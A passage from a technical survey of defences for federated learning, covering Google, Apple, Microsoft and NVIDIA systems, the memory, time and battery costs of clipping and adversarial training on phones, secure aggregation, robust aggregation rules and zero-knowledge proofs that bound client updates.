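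But attestation does not check what people type. An attacker could buy 50 genuine phones, install the genuine keyboard, and type sentences that link a company's name with an insult. If 10,000 phones are available and the server picks 300 at random, an average of 1.5 of the attacker's phones will take part in each round. If every phone holds the same amount of text, the attacker's phones will supply about 0.5% of the data behind the update, on average. Bonawitz and colleagues mention this kind of attack, in which a content farm uses uncompromised phones to steer the model, but do not address it.

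Clipping helps here because the attacker's phones run the genuine app and follow the plan. Each planted sentence would have a limited effect on the phone's update, but the attacker could still type many of them. Without attestation, the attacker could remove the clipping step from the app. Any defence that runs on the phone depends on the phone running the right software, and Bonawitz and colleagues claim only that attestation gives "some protection" against poisoning from compromised devices.

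### Apple's plug-ins

Apple originally built its system to test and adjust features such as speech recognition on users' own data. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) explains that adapting the speech system to a user required specialised code that did not involve neural networks. Apple therefore let each application supply a plug-in that processes the application's data on the phone and can carry out any computation. Apple added support for training neural networks later.

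Google's server chose which phones would work on a task, whereas in Apple's system much of this selection happens on the phone:

1. The phone downloads a list of available tasks for each plug-in.
2. It picks a task at random from those whose conditions it meets. The conditions can include the type of device, the version of the operating system and the kind of data on the phone.
3. It downloads the full task, including any model files.
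4. The plug-in runs the task, and the phone sends back the result.

Apple's phones also have to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network. They have to pass attestation, and the user must have opted in to data collection. Apple provides a shared data store for applications, which can keep a random sample of the user's interactions, delete records after a set number of days, or overwrite the oldest record once the store reaches a fixed size. Google left storage to each app and only recommended similar limits.

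A plug-in could include almost any defence that the phone has enough memory and time to run. Changing the defence later is harder, because new plug-in code presumably has to wait for a software update, while model files can go out with the next task. Ji and colleagues, who trained a model that picks an app to handle a spoken request, put the data preparation inside the model so that they could change it without changing the code on the phone. They recommend keeping application-specific code out of plug-ins. A filter or a capped loss would be easiest to update if engineers could build it into the model files in the same way.

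Even an ordinary training setting could be awkward to change. Ji and colleagues found it hard to control the learning rate on phones, so in their simulations they fixed it at a fairly high value and varied the server's learning rate instead.

### Microsoft's Project Florida

Microsoft's system, presented in *Project Florida* (Madrigal Diaz, Manoel and colleagues, 2023), puts the training code in the app. Engineers write an ordinary training loop with whatever machine learning software suits the device, and the app's developers then distribute it through their normal release process.

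Adding per-example clipping to such a loop would be easy, since the engineers can choose software that supports it and ship it with the app. Correcting a mistake would be slower than in Google's system, because the engineers would have to release a new version of the app and wait for people to install it, while Google could send a corrected plan the next time a phone checked in. During the wait, some phones would run the old loop and others the new one.

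Project Florida also lets engineers supply their own program for combining updates on the server. With secure aggregation, however, that program receives only the summed updates from each group of devices. Madrigal Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves limited room for new aggregation methods.

The system can check attestations from Google's and Huawei's services. Microsoft tested it on real workloads with up to 70,000 connected devices, while Google's system had about 10 million phones active each day in 2019.

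### Training among hospitals or banks

Organisations that train a model together usually run the software on their own machines, which avoids most of the problems with old phones and interrupted jobs. One common framework is NVIDIA's open-source FLARE. According to NVIDIA's *Security FAQ*, each participant receives a kit with certificates and settings, then installs and starts the software on its own computer. A machine with 8 GB of memory is enough, although deep learning runs faster with a graphics processor.

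Per-example clipping is much easier to add in this setting. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), including staff from J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York and Royal Bank of Canada, simulated five banks training a shared fraud detector. They packaged ordinary Python training scripts as jobs, which FLARE distributed to every site. They added DP-SGD, which includes this clipping, with a single call to an existing library.

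The table shows how DP-SGD affected the detector after 100 rounds. A smaller privacy budget means stronger privacy and more noise. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of fraud the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Training | Privacy budget (ε) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Without DP-SGD | None | 0.920 |
| With DP-SGD | 50 | 0.889 |
| With DP-SGD | 10 | 0.879 |
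| With DP-SGD | 1 | 0.791 |

These results show how much DP-SGD reduces accuracy, but not how well it stops poisoning. Roth and colleagues used synthetic transactions and assumed that every participant was honest. A dishonest bank could remove the clipping from its copy of the script, just as an attacker could remove it from an altered keyboard app. The other banks would at least know which organisations were taking part.

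Organisations also have reason to distrust code from outside. NVIDIA warns on its developer site that, by default, FLARE runs whatever code external data scientists submit, even if that code uploads private data. The code can also change from one job to the next without anyone noticing. With a custom set-up, the data's owner can review the code before it runs. NVIDIA's *Identity Security* describes stricter rules, under which an organisation accepts custom code only from its own researchers. Under these rules, an outside engineer would have to persuade each organisation to install a defence.

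Participants can also add their own protections. NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management* describes how each site can install filters that apply to every job of a given type, whatever the job's author has specified. Some filters act on what the site receives from the server, and others act on the results before the site sends them. A hospital could use the first kind to reject a suspicious model, and the sample policy includes one called BadModelDetector.

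FLIP, a federated learning platform from the London AI Centre, lets its users change the data loading, the model and the training loop at the participating sites but, for security reasons, not what happens on the server. The London AI Centre's *Federated Learning Nodes* lists a few fixed job types, including federated averaging. A FLIP user could therefore add gradient clipping at every site, but could not replace the averaging with a robust rule such as Krum unless the platform offered it as a job type.

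## What limits on memory, time and battery do to defences

Even engineers who can change the training code may find that a defence needs more memory or time than their machines can provide. On rented machines, the extra work mostly costs money, but a phone has a fixed amount of memory and trains only while its owner isn't using it.

Adversarial training has a clear use on phones. *FLINT* (Wang, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) describes LinkedIn's system for planning federated learning and gives the example of a model that detects scam messages. A scammer who extracts the model's weights from a phone can keep rewording a message until the model lets it through. Training the model to resist this takes a lot of computation, which is a bigger problem when the training runs on a phone.

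### Attack steps multiply the computation

An ordinary training step takes one forward pass, in which the model computes its answers and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Adversarial training first has to find the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The usual search, projected gradient descent, takes $K$ steps of the form

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta_k + \alpha\, \nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y)\big)$$

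where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ brings the result back within the permitted changes. Every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass, and updating the weights needs one more of each. The total is $K + 1$ times as many passes as in ordinary training, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. With $K = 10$, that is 11 times as many.

Arithmetic grows a little less than the number of passes. A full backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, so an ordinary training step takes the equivalent of three forward passes. An attack step takes about two, because it needs the gradient only for the input, not for the weights. Ten attack steps and one update therefore take about 23, nearly eight times as much as an ordinary step. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts the figure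 at nine times for TRADES, a variant that also compares the model's outputs on clean and altered images.

Adversarial training is slow even on data-centre hardware. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), training one large image classifier on CIFAR-10 with seven attack steps took about four days on a single graphics card. The paper's shortcut uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the altered image. It trains on each batch several times in a row, so that the attack can build up, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the dataset, which keeps the total time close to that of ordinary training. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), but it doesn't save memory.

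### Per-example gradients multiply the memory

Per-example clipping adds less computation but can take far more memory. Ordinary training stores one gradient for the whole batch, while a simple implementation of clipping stores one for each example. *Opacus* (2021), which presents a software library for private training, compares the two. With $m$ examples in a batch, $P$ trainable weights, and $A$ for the memory that one example's inputs, label and outputs take up, the requirements are roughly

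$$M_{\text{ordinary}} = mA + 2P, \qquad M_{\text{per-example}} = mA + (m+1)P$$

The next-word model that Google trained on phones in 2019 had about 1.4 million weights, or 5.6 MB at four bytes each. With 32 examples per batch, the memory that depends on $P$ grows from 11 MB to 185 MB. For a model with 25 million weights, it would grow from 200 MB to 3.3 GB, which is more than the total memory of the 2 GB phones that Google's system accepted.

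The phone could instead process one example at a time, clip its gradient, add it to a running total and discard it. This brings memory use back to near the level of ordinary training, but the phone can no longer process many examples in parallel. *How to DP-fy ML* describes this kind of accumulation for small batches.

Ghost clipping avoids storing the gradients at all. For one layer and one example, let $a_i$ be the layer's input and $e_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient for the layer's weights is the table of all products of their entries, and the length of that table is easy to find:

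$$g_i = e_i a_i^{\top}, \qquad \|g_i\| = \|e_i\| \, \|a_i\|$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but the software needs only 2,000 numbers to find the length of the gradient. It adds up the squared lengths over all layers and takes the square root to get the length of the example's full gradient. It then multiplies the example's loss by

$$r_i = \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)$$

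where $C$ is the clipping threshold. A second backward pass on the reweighted losses gives the sum of the clipped gradients. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) introduced the method and reported almost the same memory use as in ordinary training. By the count above, the second backward pass adds up to two thirds to the cost of a step.

For text, each layer processes every token and the gradient is a sum over tokens, so ghost clipping has to compare every pair of tokens. Its memory use therefore grows with the square of the text's length. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) describes a mixed method that uses either ghost clipping or explicit gradients for each layer, whichever needs less memory. A 20-token phone message has only 400 pairs, so ghost clipping should suit the keyboard well.

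### Two to three minutes per round

Google's next-word model took 3,000 training rounds over five days, an average of 2.4 minutes per round. If training took 30 seconds of each round and downloading, waiting and uploading took the rest, a defence that made training take 11 times as long would lengthen each round to 7.4 minutes and the whole run to more than 15 days.

Longer rounds also lose more phones. In 2019, between 6% and 10% of the selected phones dropped out because of errors, network failures or owners who started using them. The server therefore selected 130% of the phones it needed, which is 390 for a round of 300, and stopped when enough had reported. In one group of phones described by Bonawitz and colleagues, 75% delivered an update in time, 22% finished training but reported too late, and 2% were interrupted. If interruptions come at a steady rate, a session three times as long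 would raise that 2% to about 6%. The server can lose 23% of the selected phones before a round falls short, so it could tolerate some extra interruptions, but it would have to keep the round open long enough for the slower phones to finish.

Wang and colleagues at LinkedIn measured how long it took to train five models on 27 kinds of phone and tablet, with 5,000 training records each. The last column shows their average times multiplied by 11.

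| Model | Weights | Average training time | With ten attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small network | 1,510 | 5 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Network with sparse inputs | 189,000 | 62 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Network with a medium-sized embedding | 208,000 | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Convolutional network with a large embedding | 390,000 | 70 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Network trained on several tasks | 922,000 | 238 seconds | 44 minutes |

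An embedding is a table that turns words or categories into lists of numbers. The second and third models have almost the same number of weights, but their training times differ by a factor of about 20, so engineers have to measure a defence's resource use on phones rather than estimate it from the size of the model. Training time also varies between devices, with a standard deviation of 178 seconds for the largest model, so engineers have to look at more than the average.

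Most users have far fewer than 5,000 records. LinkedIn's three sample datasets averaged 99, 184 and 1.5 records per user. With 184 records, the largest model would train in about 9 seconds, or just over a minute and a half with ten attack steps. But one user had more than 100,000 records, so the engineers would need to limit how many each phone trains on.

### Battery rules and energy

A defence that uses the processor heavily can also change which phones are allowed to train. LinkedIn considered three conditions for training on phones that run one of its apps. 70% of devices had a Wi-Fi connection, 34% had a battery level of at least 80%, and 93% had a recent operating system. Only 22% met all three conditions. Multiplying the three shares gives almost exactly that figure, so about 65% would qualify without the battery rule. Wang and colleagues recommend the battery rule for models that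 use the processor heavily. Adding a defence that makes a model do so could therefore cut the number of eligible phones by two thirds.

*Moss* (2025), which proposes a method for training models of different sizes together, measured the energy that phones used over whole training runs. Its method used an average of 7.2 kJ, or 10.8% of a full charge on a Huawei Mate X3. Other methods it compared used up to 79.6 kJ, more than the battery holds. If ten attack steps multiplied the energy by 11, even the 7.2 kJ run would need more than a full charge. The true increase should be smaller because the attack steps do not add to the energy used to send updates. Phones that train only while charging will not drain their batteries, but they still use electricity and heat up.

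Calculated energy figures can be unreliable. *A Methodology to Assess Power Modeling in Energy-Aware Federated Learning* (2026) tested two ways of estimating processor power on two Android phones. The simplified formula common in federated learning was wrong by up to 959%, while a formula based on the processor's actual voltage was accurate to within 10%.

### Whose data the model loses

Phones that cannot finish in time tend to be older and cheaper. Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*, sorted more than 50,000 phones in a European capital into three tiers by age, price and speed. Phones in the top tier scored about four times as high on a speed test as those in the bottom tier. The bottom tier made up 22% of phones in the capital but 41% in an earlier nationwide count, so a defence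 tested on phones in the capital could exclude a much larger share of people elsewhere.

People with cheaper phones also travelled less widely and followed more regular routes. When Zanella and colleagues trained a model to predict where people would go next, choosing clients evenly from all three tiers improved their measure of fairness by up to 34% without lowering accuracy. Overall accuracy may therefore not reveal that a model serves some users badly. Bonawitz and colleagues relied on live tests of each finished model to catch such problems and had seen none by 2019, but these tests could miss a loss limited to people with old phones if the results were averaged over all users.

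Phones can miss training because they are unavailable, as well as because they are slow. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, simulated training with a week of records from 136,000 phones. More than 30% of the phones had not taken part by the time the model finished learning, and the most active 30% did 81% of the computation. The main cause was the phones' state, such as whether they were charging and on Wi-Fi, rather than their speed. A heavy defence also makes this worse because the phone must stay idle and connected for longer.

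Excluding phones can help an attacker. In the earlier example, the attacker controlled 50 of the 10,000 available phones, and each round of 300 phones included an average of 1.5 of them. If a battery rule excludes two thirds of the ordinary phones while the attacker keeps all 50 charged, that average rises to 4.5. Adversarial training would not offset this, because it protects against altered inputs rather than poisoned data.

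### Training one part of the model at a time

Limiting adversarial training to phones capable of running it can make the shared model less robust. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *FADE* with 100 simulated clients. Robust accuracy, the share of adversarially altered test images that the model classifies correctly, was 33.3% on CIFAR-10 when every client trained adversarially. It fell to 19.2% when only 20 clients did so and the rest trained normally. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it fell from 66.9% to 48.6%.

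FADE instead lets weak devices train adversarially on part of the model. It divides the network into modules, each made up of neighbouring layers, and gives each module a small extra output layer so that it can make its own predictions. Each round then has four steps:

1. Every selected client picks one module at random. Clients with little memory divide the model into smaller modules than the others do.
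2. The client runs its data through the earlier layers to get the module's inputs.
3. It searches for the changes to these inputs that raise the module's own loss most, and trains the module to withstand them.
4. The server averages each layer over the clients that trained it.

Each module must withstand any change that the module before it can pass on. For example, if a small change to the image can move the first module's output by at most $\epsilon_1$, the second module must withstand any change of up to $\epsilon_1$ in its input. Tang and colleagues proved that the whole model is robust if every module meets this condition and each module's loss curves steeply enough as its output changes.

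FADE cut the number of weights a client had to load by more than 40% with two modules and by more than 70% with four. It cut computation by 50% to 75%. The memory figures exclude the intermediate values that training must also store.

*FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) develops the idea further. It trains the modules in order and freezes each one before starting the next. The server adds layers to a module until the next layer would exceed the memory of the weakest client. It also adjusts the size of the attack during training, increasing it if accuracy on clean images rises too far relative to robust accuracy and reducing it if accuracy on clean images falls too far. Clients with memory and speed to spare train several modules together, as long as this takes no longer than the slowest client needs to train one.

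The table compares both methods with full adversarial training, which trains the whole model on every client. In the FADE results, 20% of clients could train the whole model and 80% trained one of two modules. Arrows point from full adversarial training to the less demanding method.

| Method and dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FADE, Fashion-MNIST | 78.4% → 78.7% | 66.9% → 66.7% |
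| FADE, CIFAR-10 | 64.7% → 65.4% | 33.3% → 32.2% |
| FedProphet, CIFAR-10 | 79.7% → 77.8% | 56.8% → 59.2% |
| FedProphet, CIFAR-10, mostly weak devices | 79.7% → 76.5% | 56.8% → 59.5% |
| FedProphet, Caltech-256 | 46.6% → 45.0% | 19.8% → 19.7% |
| FedProphet, Caltech-256, mostly weak devices | 46.6% → 43.4% | 19.8% → 14.9% |

FedProphet lost little accuracy except on Caltech-256, a dataset of larger photographs in 256 categories, when most devices were weak. It depended heavily on the stronger clients. When no client trained more than one module at a time, clean accuracy on Caltech-256 dropped to 14.7% and robust accuracy to 7.9%.

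FedProphet reports an 80% cut in memory, from 302 MB to about 60 MB for the CIFAR-10 model and from 1,130 MB to about 224 MB for the Caltech-256 model. These memory figures were calculated. Training was 2.4 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 times as fast on Caltech-256, or 1.9 and 7.7 times as fast when most devices were weak. The speedups came largely from avoiding memory swapping, in which a device without enough memory keeps moving parts of the model to and from storage, so a phone that can hold the whole model would gain much less. The devices were also simulated, and the list consisted mostly of graphics cards and other specialised boards, with a single iPhone chip for each dataset.

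A simpler alternative is to train a smaller model. On CIFAR-10, a small network that needed a fifth of the memory reached 66.6% clean and 54.3% robust accuracy. FedProphet scored 11 and 5 percentage points higher. Whether that gain justifies the added complexity depends on the application. This is still an open question for the keyboard and the scam detector, because both methods make small continuous changes to images, which are not possible in text. Tang and colleagues suggest changing the numbers that represent each token instead, but leave this to future work.

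### Moving adversarial training to the server

Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *TrajSyn*, take all the extra work away from the clients. The server has plenty of computing power but no access to the clients' data, so TrajSyn creates artificial training images from the clients' updates:

1. The clients train normally, and the server saves the weights that each one sends in every round. The sequence of weights from one client is its trajectory.
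2. The server starts with 500 real images of its own. It picks a point on some client's trajectory, where the weights were $\theta_t$, and trains a copy of that model on the 500 images to get new weights $\hat\theta$.
3. It compares $\hat\theta$ with the client's weights at a later point, $\theta_{t+N}$, and alters the images to reduce

$$\frac{\|\hat\theta - \theta_{t+N}\|^2}{\|\theta_t - \theta_{t+N}\|^2}$$

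4. After 2,000 repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the server adversarially trains the shared model on the altered images and sends it to the clients.

A value of zero in step 3 would mean that the artificial images had moved the model to exactly the same point as the client's own data did. Gupta and colleagues tested TrajSyn on CIFAR-10 with two small networks and 11 clients, including the server.

| Network and training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Client time per step |
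|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, ordinary | 74.8% | 41.7% | 10.1 ms |
| ConvNet, full adversarial training | 70.5% | 59.0% | 16.5 ms |
| ConvNet, TrajSyn | 70.5% | 51.8% | 10.1 ms |
| AlexNet, ordinary | 74.4% | 35.3% | 9.8 ms |
| AlexNet, full adversarial training | 68.9% | 58.3% | 15.1 ms |
| AlexNet, TrajSyn | 66.2% | 53.1% | 9.8 ms |

TrajSyn scores 5 to 7 points lower in robust accuracy than full adversarial training. The test was also fairly easy, since the attack could change each pixel by at most 2 levels out of 255, compared with 8 in the FedProphet tests. Full adversarial training took only 55% to 63% longer per training step in this test. Running ten attack steps on every batch should add far more time than that, so the clients probably ran fewer attack steps or ran them less often.

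A second version of TrajSyn repeats the whole federated run and adds adversarial training on the server after every round. This raised clean accuracy but doubled the clients' work to about 20 ms per step, more than the full adversarial training that TrajSyn was meant to replace.

Starting from real images matters a great deal. In a separate test, a model trained on the artificial images reached 58% clean accuracy when the server had started from real images and 28% when it had started from random noise. The server held about 4,500 real images in total, and Gupta and colleagues do not report what happens if it trains adversarially on those directly, so it is hard to know how much the trajectories contribute. The keyboard's engineers have no typed messages to start from, only proxy data such as Wikipedia.

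TrajSyn as published is incompatible with secure aggregation, because it needs every client's weights. It also depends on a log of individual updates, which another protection in Google's 2019 system rules out. That system kept updates in memory until it had combined them, so that there was no log to steal. Gupta and colleagues describe the method as preserving privacy because raw data never leaves the client, but they did not test whether the artificial images reveal anything about a particular client's data.

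The server could try to work from the sequence of shared models, which it sees even with secure aggregation. That would give it one trajectory instead of 11, and nobody has shown that one is enough. Even if the server could see every update, a phone chosen from millions may take part in only a few rounds and leave no trajectory to follow, whereas all 11 clients in the experiment took part in every round. TrajSyn is better suited to a small group of hospitals or banks that are willing to show the server their updates. But these organisations can usually run adversarial training on their own machines, with better results.

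## Combining updates that the server cannot inspect

TrajSyn and most forms of robust aggregation require access to every client's update. Secure aggregation hides individual updates because, as Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL*, researchers have reconstructed private training data from the gradients clients send. The keyboard's engineers therefore have to limit hostile updates without inspecting them.

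### How the masks cancel

Suppose we want to add up the updates from three phones, A, B and C, for a single weight. The updates are 2, 5 and −1. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 99 + 1 gives 0. Each pair of phones secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask: 40 for A and B, 17 for A and C, and 62 for B and C. In each pair, the phone whose letter comes first subtracts the mask from its update, and the other adds the mask to its own.

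| Phone | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −40 − 17 | 45 |
| B | 5 | +40 − 62 | 83 |
| C | −1 | +17 + 62 | 78 |

The server adds 45, 83 and 78 to get 206, which wraps around to 6, the correct sum of the updates. It cannot learn anything about A's update from 45 alone, because the random masks made every result from 0 to 99 equally likely.

Real systems use a much larger wrap-around number $q$ and a separate mask for every weight. They also have to cope with phones that disappear halfway through. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, describe a protocol with four phases:

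1. **Sharing seeds.** Pairs of phones agree on seeds, short random numbers from which both can generate the same long list of masks $s_{ij}$. Each phone also picks a seed for a private mask $s_i$. It splits its secrets into shares and distributes them among other phones, so that only a large enough group can recover them.
2. **Uploading.** Phone $i$ masks its update $x_i$ and sends the server

$$y_i = x_i + s_i + \sum_{j<i} s_{ij} - \sum_{j>i} s_{ij} \pmod q$$

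3. **Agreeing on dropouts.** The server and the phones settle which uploads arrived.
4. **Unmasking.** For every phone that delivered an upload, the others send shares of its private seed. For every phone that dropped out, they send shares of the seeds it had in common with others. The server can then subtract the masks that did not cancel.

The private mask protects phones whose uploads are late. If the server wrongly counted B as a dropout, it would obtain B's shared masks, and it could then unmask B's upload on arrival if $s_B$ did not also protect it. The phones must therefore never release both kinds of share for the same phone.

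In the original protocol, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, each pair of phones shared a mask. If 30 of 300 phones dropped out, the server had to regenerate 30 × 270 = 8,100 masks, each as long as the model. If 300 of 3,000 dropped out, it had to regenerate 810,000. Bonawitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that this kind of computation limited secure aggregation to hundreds of phones, so Google split larger rounds into groups and added up the groups' sums.

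In a 2020 version by Bell and colleagues, each phone shares masks with only a few others. If each phone has 40 partners and 300 of 3,000 phones drop out, the server must regenerate about 10,800 masks. Bell and colleagues also found a faster way to generate masks, which cut the server's unmasking time from 1,650 seconds to 10.3 with 10,000 clients, about a million numbers per client and 10% dropouts.

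### Rules that compare updates

Let $n$ be the number of clients in a round, $d$ the number of weights, and $\Delta_k[j]$ client $k$'s change to weight $j$. The coordinate-wise median handles each weight separately and takes the middle value:

$$\text{median}\big(\Delta_1[j], \dots, \Delta_n[j]\big)$$

The trimmed mean also handles each weight separately. It sorts the values from $\Delta_{(1)}[j]$ to $\Delta_{(n)}[j]$, drops the $b$ smallest and the $b$ largest, and averages the rest:

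$$\frac{1}{n-2b} \sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} \Delta_{(i)}[j]$$

Krum looks at whole updates. It assumes that at most $f$ clients are hostile and gives each update the score

$$\text{score}(k) = \sum_{l \in N_k} \|\Delta_k - \Delta_l\|^2$$

where $N_k$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to update $k$. The server uses the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others.

Norm bounding shortens any update longer than $B$ and then averages as usual:

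$$\tilde\Delta_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{B}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)$$

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give formulas for how much computation each rule needs. The third column applies these formulas to a round of 300 phones and Google's next-word model with 1.4 million weights, ignoring constant factors.

| Rule | Cost grows with | Rough number of operations | Compares clients |
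|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | $dn$ | 420 million | No |
| Median | $dn$ | 420 million | Yes |
| Trimmed mean | $dn \log n$ | 3.5 billion | Yes |
| Krum | $dn^2$ | 126 billion | Yes |

A data centre can handle any of these, but the server has only the sum. Suppose five phones send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 30 for one weight. The sum is 30.8 and the median is 0.2. If all five had sent 6.16, the sum would be the same but the median would be 6.16, so the server cannot work out the median from the sum alone.

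The engineers could compare the sums of different groups instead. But if all 10,000 available phones took part in groups of about 300, the attacker's 50 phones would end up in roughly 26 of the 33 groups, so the median group would probably contain a hostile phone too.

Another option is encryption that allows any calculation on hidden numbers. *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that encryption limited to simple operations such as addition is often at least 85 times as efficient as this. Its system uses two servers, and each client calculates its own weight in the average and proves that it did so correctly. Systems with several servers usually rely on the servers not colluding. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that this is hard to arrange, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers. Protected hardware could also compare updates without showing them to the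 engineers.

### How well the rules work when the server can see everything

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on two image datasets, in 2,040 settings. The table shows average results for handwritten digits. Untargeted attacks are meant to ruin the model's accuracy, while most of the targeted ones plant a backdoor. The FLTrust rule compares each update with one the server computes from its own small, clean dataset.

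| Rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks | Success rate of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 69.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% |

Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging against untargeted attacks, although Krum stopped many of the targeted ones. Norm bounding did better than plain averaging against untargeted attacks but did not stop many targeted ones. It does better against backdoors when attackers control only a few clients.

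Most rules also did worse when clients held different kinds of data. With several training steps per round, as in federated averaging, the median's accuracy under untargeted attacks fell from 85.9% to 59.7%, and Krum's from 72.0% to 45.8%. FLTrust's fell only from 93.3% to 90.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for such data. The keyboard has this problem, because people write about different subjects in different styles. FLTrust would need clean text that resembles what users write, which the engineers do not have.

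Krum treats updates that are far from the others as suspicious, but an honest user with unusual data also produces a distant update. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, warn that filtering out attackers removes such users too. They were also able to tune their attack so that Krum made it stronger. The keyboard's engineers cannot use rules that inspect individual updates under secure aggregation, but they therefore lose less protection than one might expect from the number of published rules.

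### Why a phone has to prove its bound

A phone can apply norm bounding without knowing any other phone's update. An honest phone computes the norm of its update, scales the update down to norm $B$ if it exceeds that limit, adds the masks and uploads the result. With 300 equally weighted phones, each honest phone can move the shared model by at most $B/300$.

A compromised phone can skip the shortening, multiply its update by 300 and upload numbers that look as random as those from any other phone. The server cannot correct this afterwards, because shortening the sum would shrink the honest contributions by the same factor. Attestation only partly protects against altered apps, so the server needs proof that each hidden update is within the bound.

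It also needs a sensible bound on the length of each update. Lycklama and colleagues set the bound at 1.5 times the median length that clients reported. A few false reports cannot move the median far, and they argue that reporting a length reveals little about a client's data. A much tighter bound slowed learning, and a much looser one let backdoors through.

### Proving a bound without revealing the update

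A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is within the bound. It first rounds the update to whole numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and sends the server a commitment, a code that fixes these numbers without disclosing them. It then proves that the committed numbers are within the bound and that its masked upload contains the same numbers.

Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, base the proof of length on an old theorem: every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares. The client finds whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_4$ such that

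$$B^2 = x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2$$

If the bound is 6 and the update is (3, 4, 2), the squares of the update's entries add up to 29. That leaves 36 − 29 = 7, which can be written as 2² + 1² + 1² + 1². If an attacker multiplies the update by ten, the squares add up to 2,900. The remainder is then negative, so it cannot be written as a sum of four squares.

The calculation, like the masks, wraps around at a very large number, so a dishonest client could look for huge values whose squares wrap around to the right total. The client therefore also proves that its numbers are too small for this to happen.

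The masks need checking too, since one client with wrong masks can make the sum meaningless. Proving that a phone generated every mask correctly would take too much computation, so RoFL and ACORN check only that the masks add up to the total the server removes.

### RoFL, ACORN and Armadillo

The table compares three systems built on such proofs. The RoFL and ACORN figures cover a bound on the largest number in an update. The Armadillo figures also cover a bound on the update's length.

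| | RoFL (2021) | ACORN (2023) | Armadillo (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the update | 262,000 | 262,000 | 16,000 |
| Client's computer | 16-processor cloud machine | Laptop | Apple M4 |
| Client time | 154 s | 76 s | 15 s |
| Upload | 51 MB | 0.84 MB | 0.66 MB |
| Server time per client | 19 s | 0.02 s, for yes-or-no entries | 0.015 s |

RoFL is now mainly of historical interest. Its upload was large because it needed a separate commitment for every weight, and the client took 477 seconds on a weaker machine. Lycklama and colleagues cut the client's time to 9 seconds by checking a random sample of the numbers. If at least 0.5% of the numbers break the bound, a sample of about 3,700 has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of missing them all. But Bell and colleagues object to this kind of sampling because an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few numbers by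 a large amount.

ACORN commits to the whole update with a single short code, and its proofs grow very slowly with the size of the model. Computation is still a problem on phones. A Pixel 6 Pro took about three times as long as the laptop, so an update of 262,000 numbers would take nearly four minutes. Google's next-word model is more than five times that size and would need about 20 minutes if time keeps growing in proportion, while its training rounds lasted only 2.4 minutes on average.

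The proofs add proportionally less time when training itself is slow. In one of Bell and colleagues' tests, a text model with 818,000 weights took 285 seconds per round with ordinary secure aggregation and 510 seconds with proofs.

Engineers can also shrink the update. Lycklama and colleagues trained an image model with 273,000 weights by adjusting only 40,000 numbers, from which a fixed formula calculated the changes to all the weights. A training round with a bound on the update's length took 208 seconds instead of an estimated 2,250, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

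The version of ACORN in the table, ACORN-detect, detects that the masks do not add up but cannot identify the client responsible. The server then has to abandon the round, so a single attacker could keep stopping the training. A second version, ACORN-robust, identifies and removes the cheating client, but it needs about 9 to 13 exchanges between the server and 1,000 clients, and the server has to wait for slow phones in each one.

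Armadillo removes cheats in three exchanges. Each client encrypts its update $x_i$ with a secret key $s_i$ of only 256 numbers:

$$y_i = A s_i + e_i + c\, x_i$$

Here $A$ is a public table of numbers, $e_i$ is random noise, and $c$ is a scaling factor large enough to keep the noise from affecting the result. Adding up the uploads gives

$$\sum_i y_i = A \sum_i s_i + \sum_i e_i + c \sum_i x_i$$

The server needs only the sum of the keys to recover the sum of the updates. A committee of 512 clients holds shares of the keys. Each member adds up its shares and sends the total to the server. The server uses these totals to reconstruct the sum of the keys, but not any individual key. A member that receives a false share can prove this to the server, which drops the client responsible and continues.

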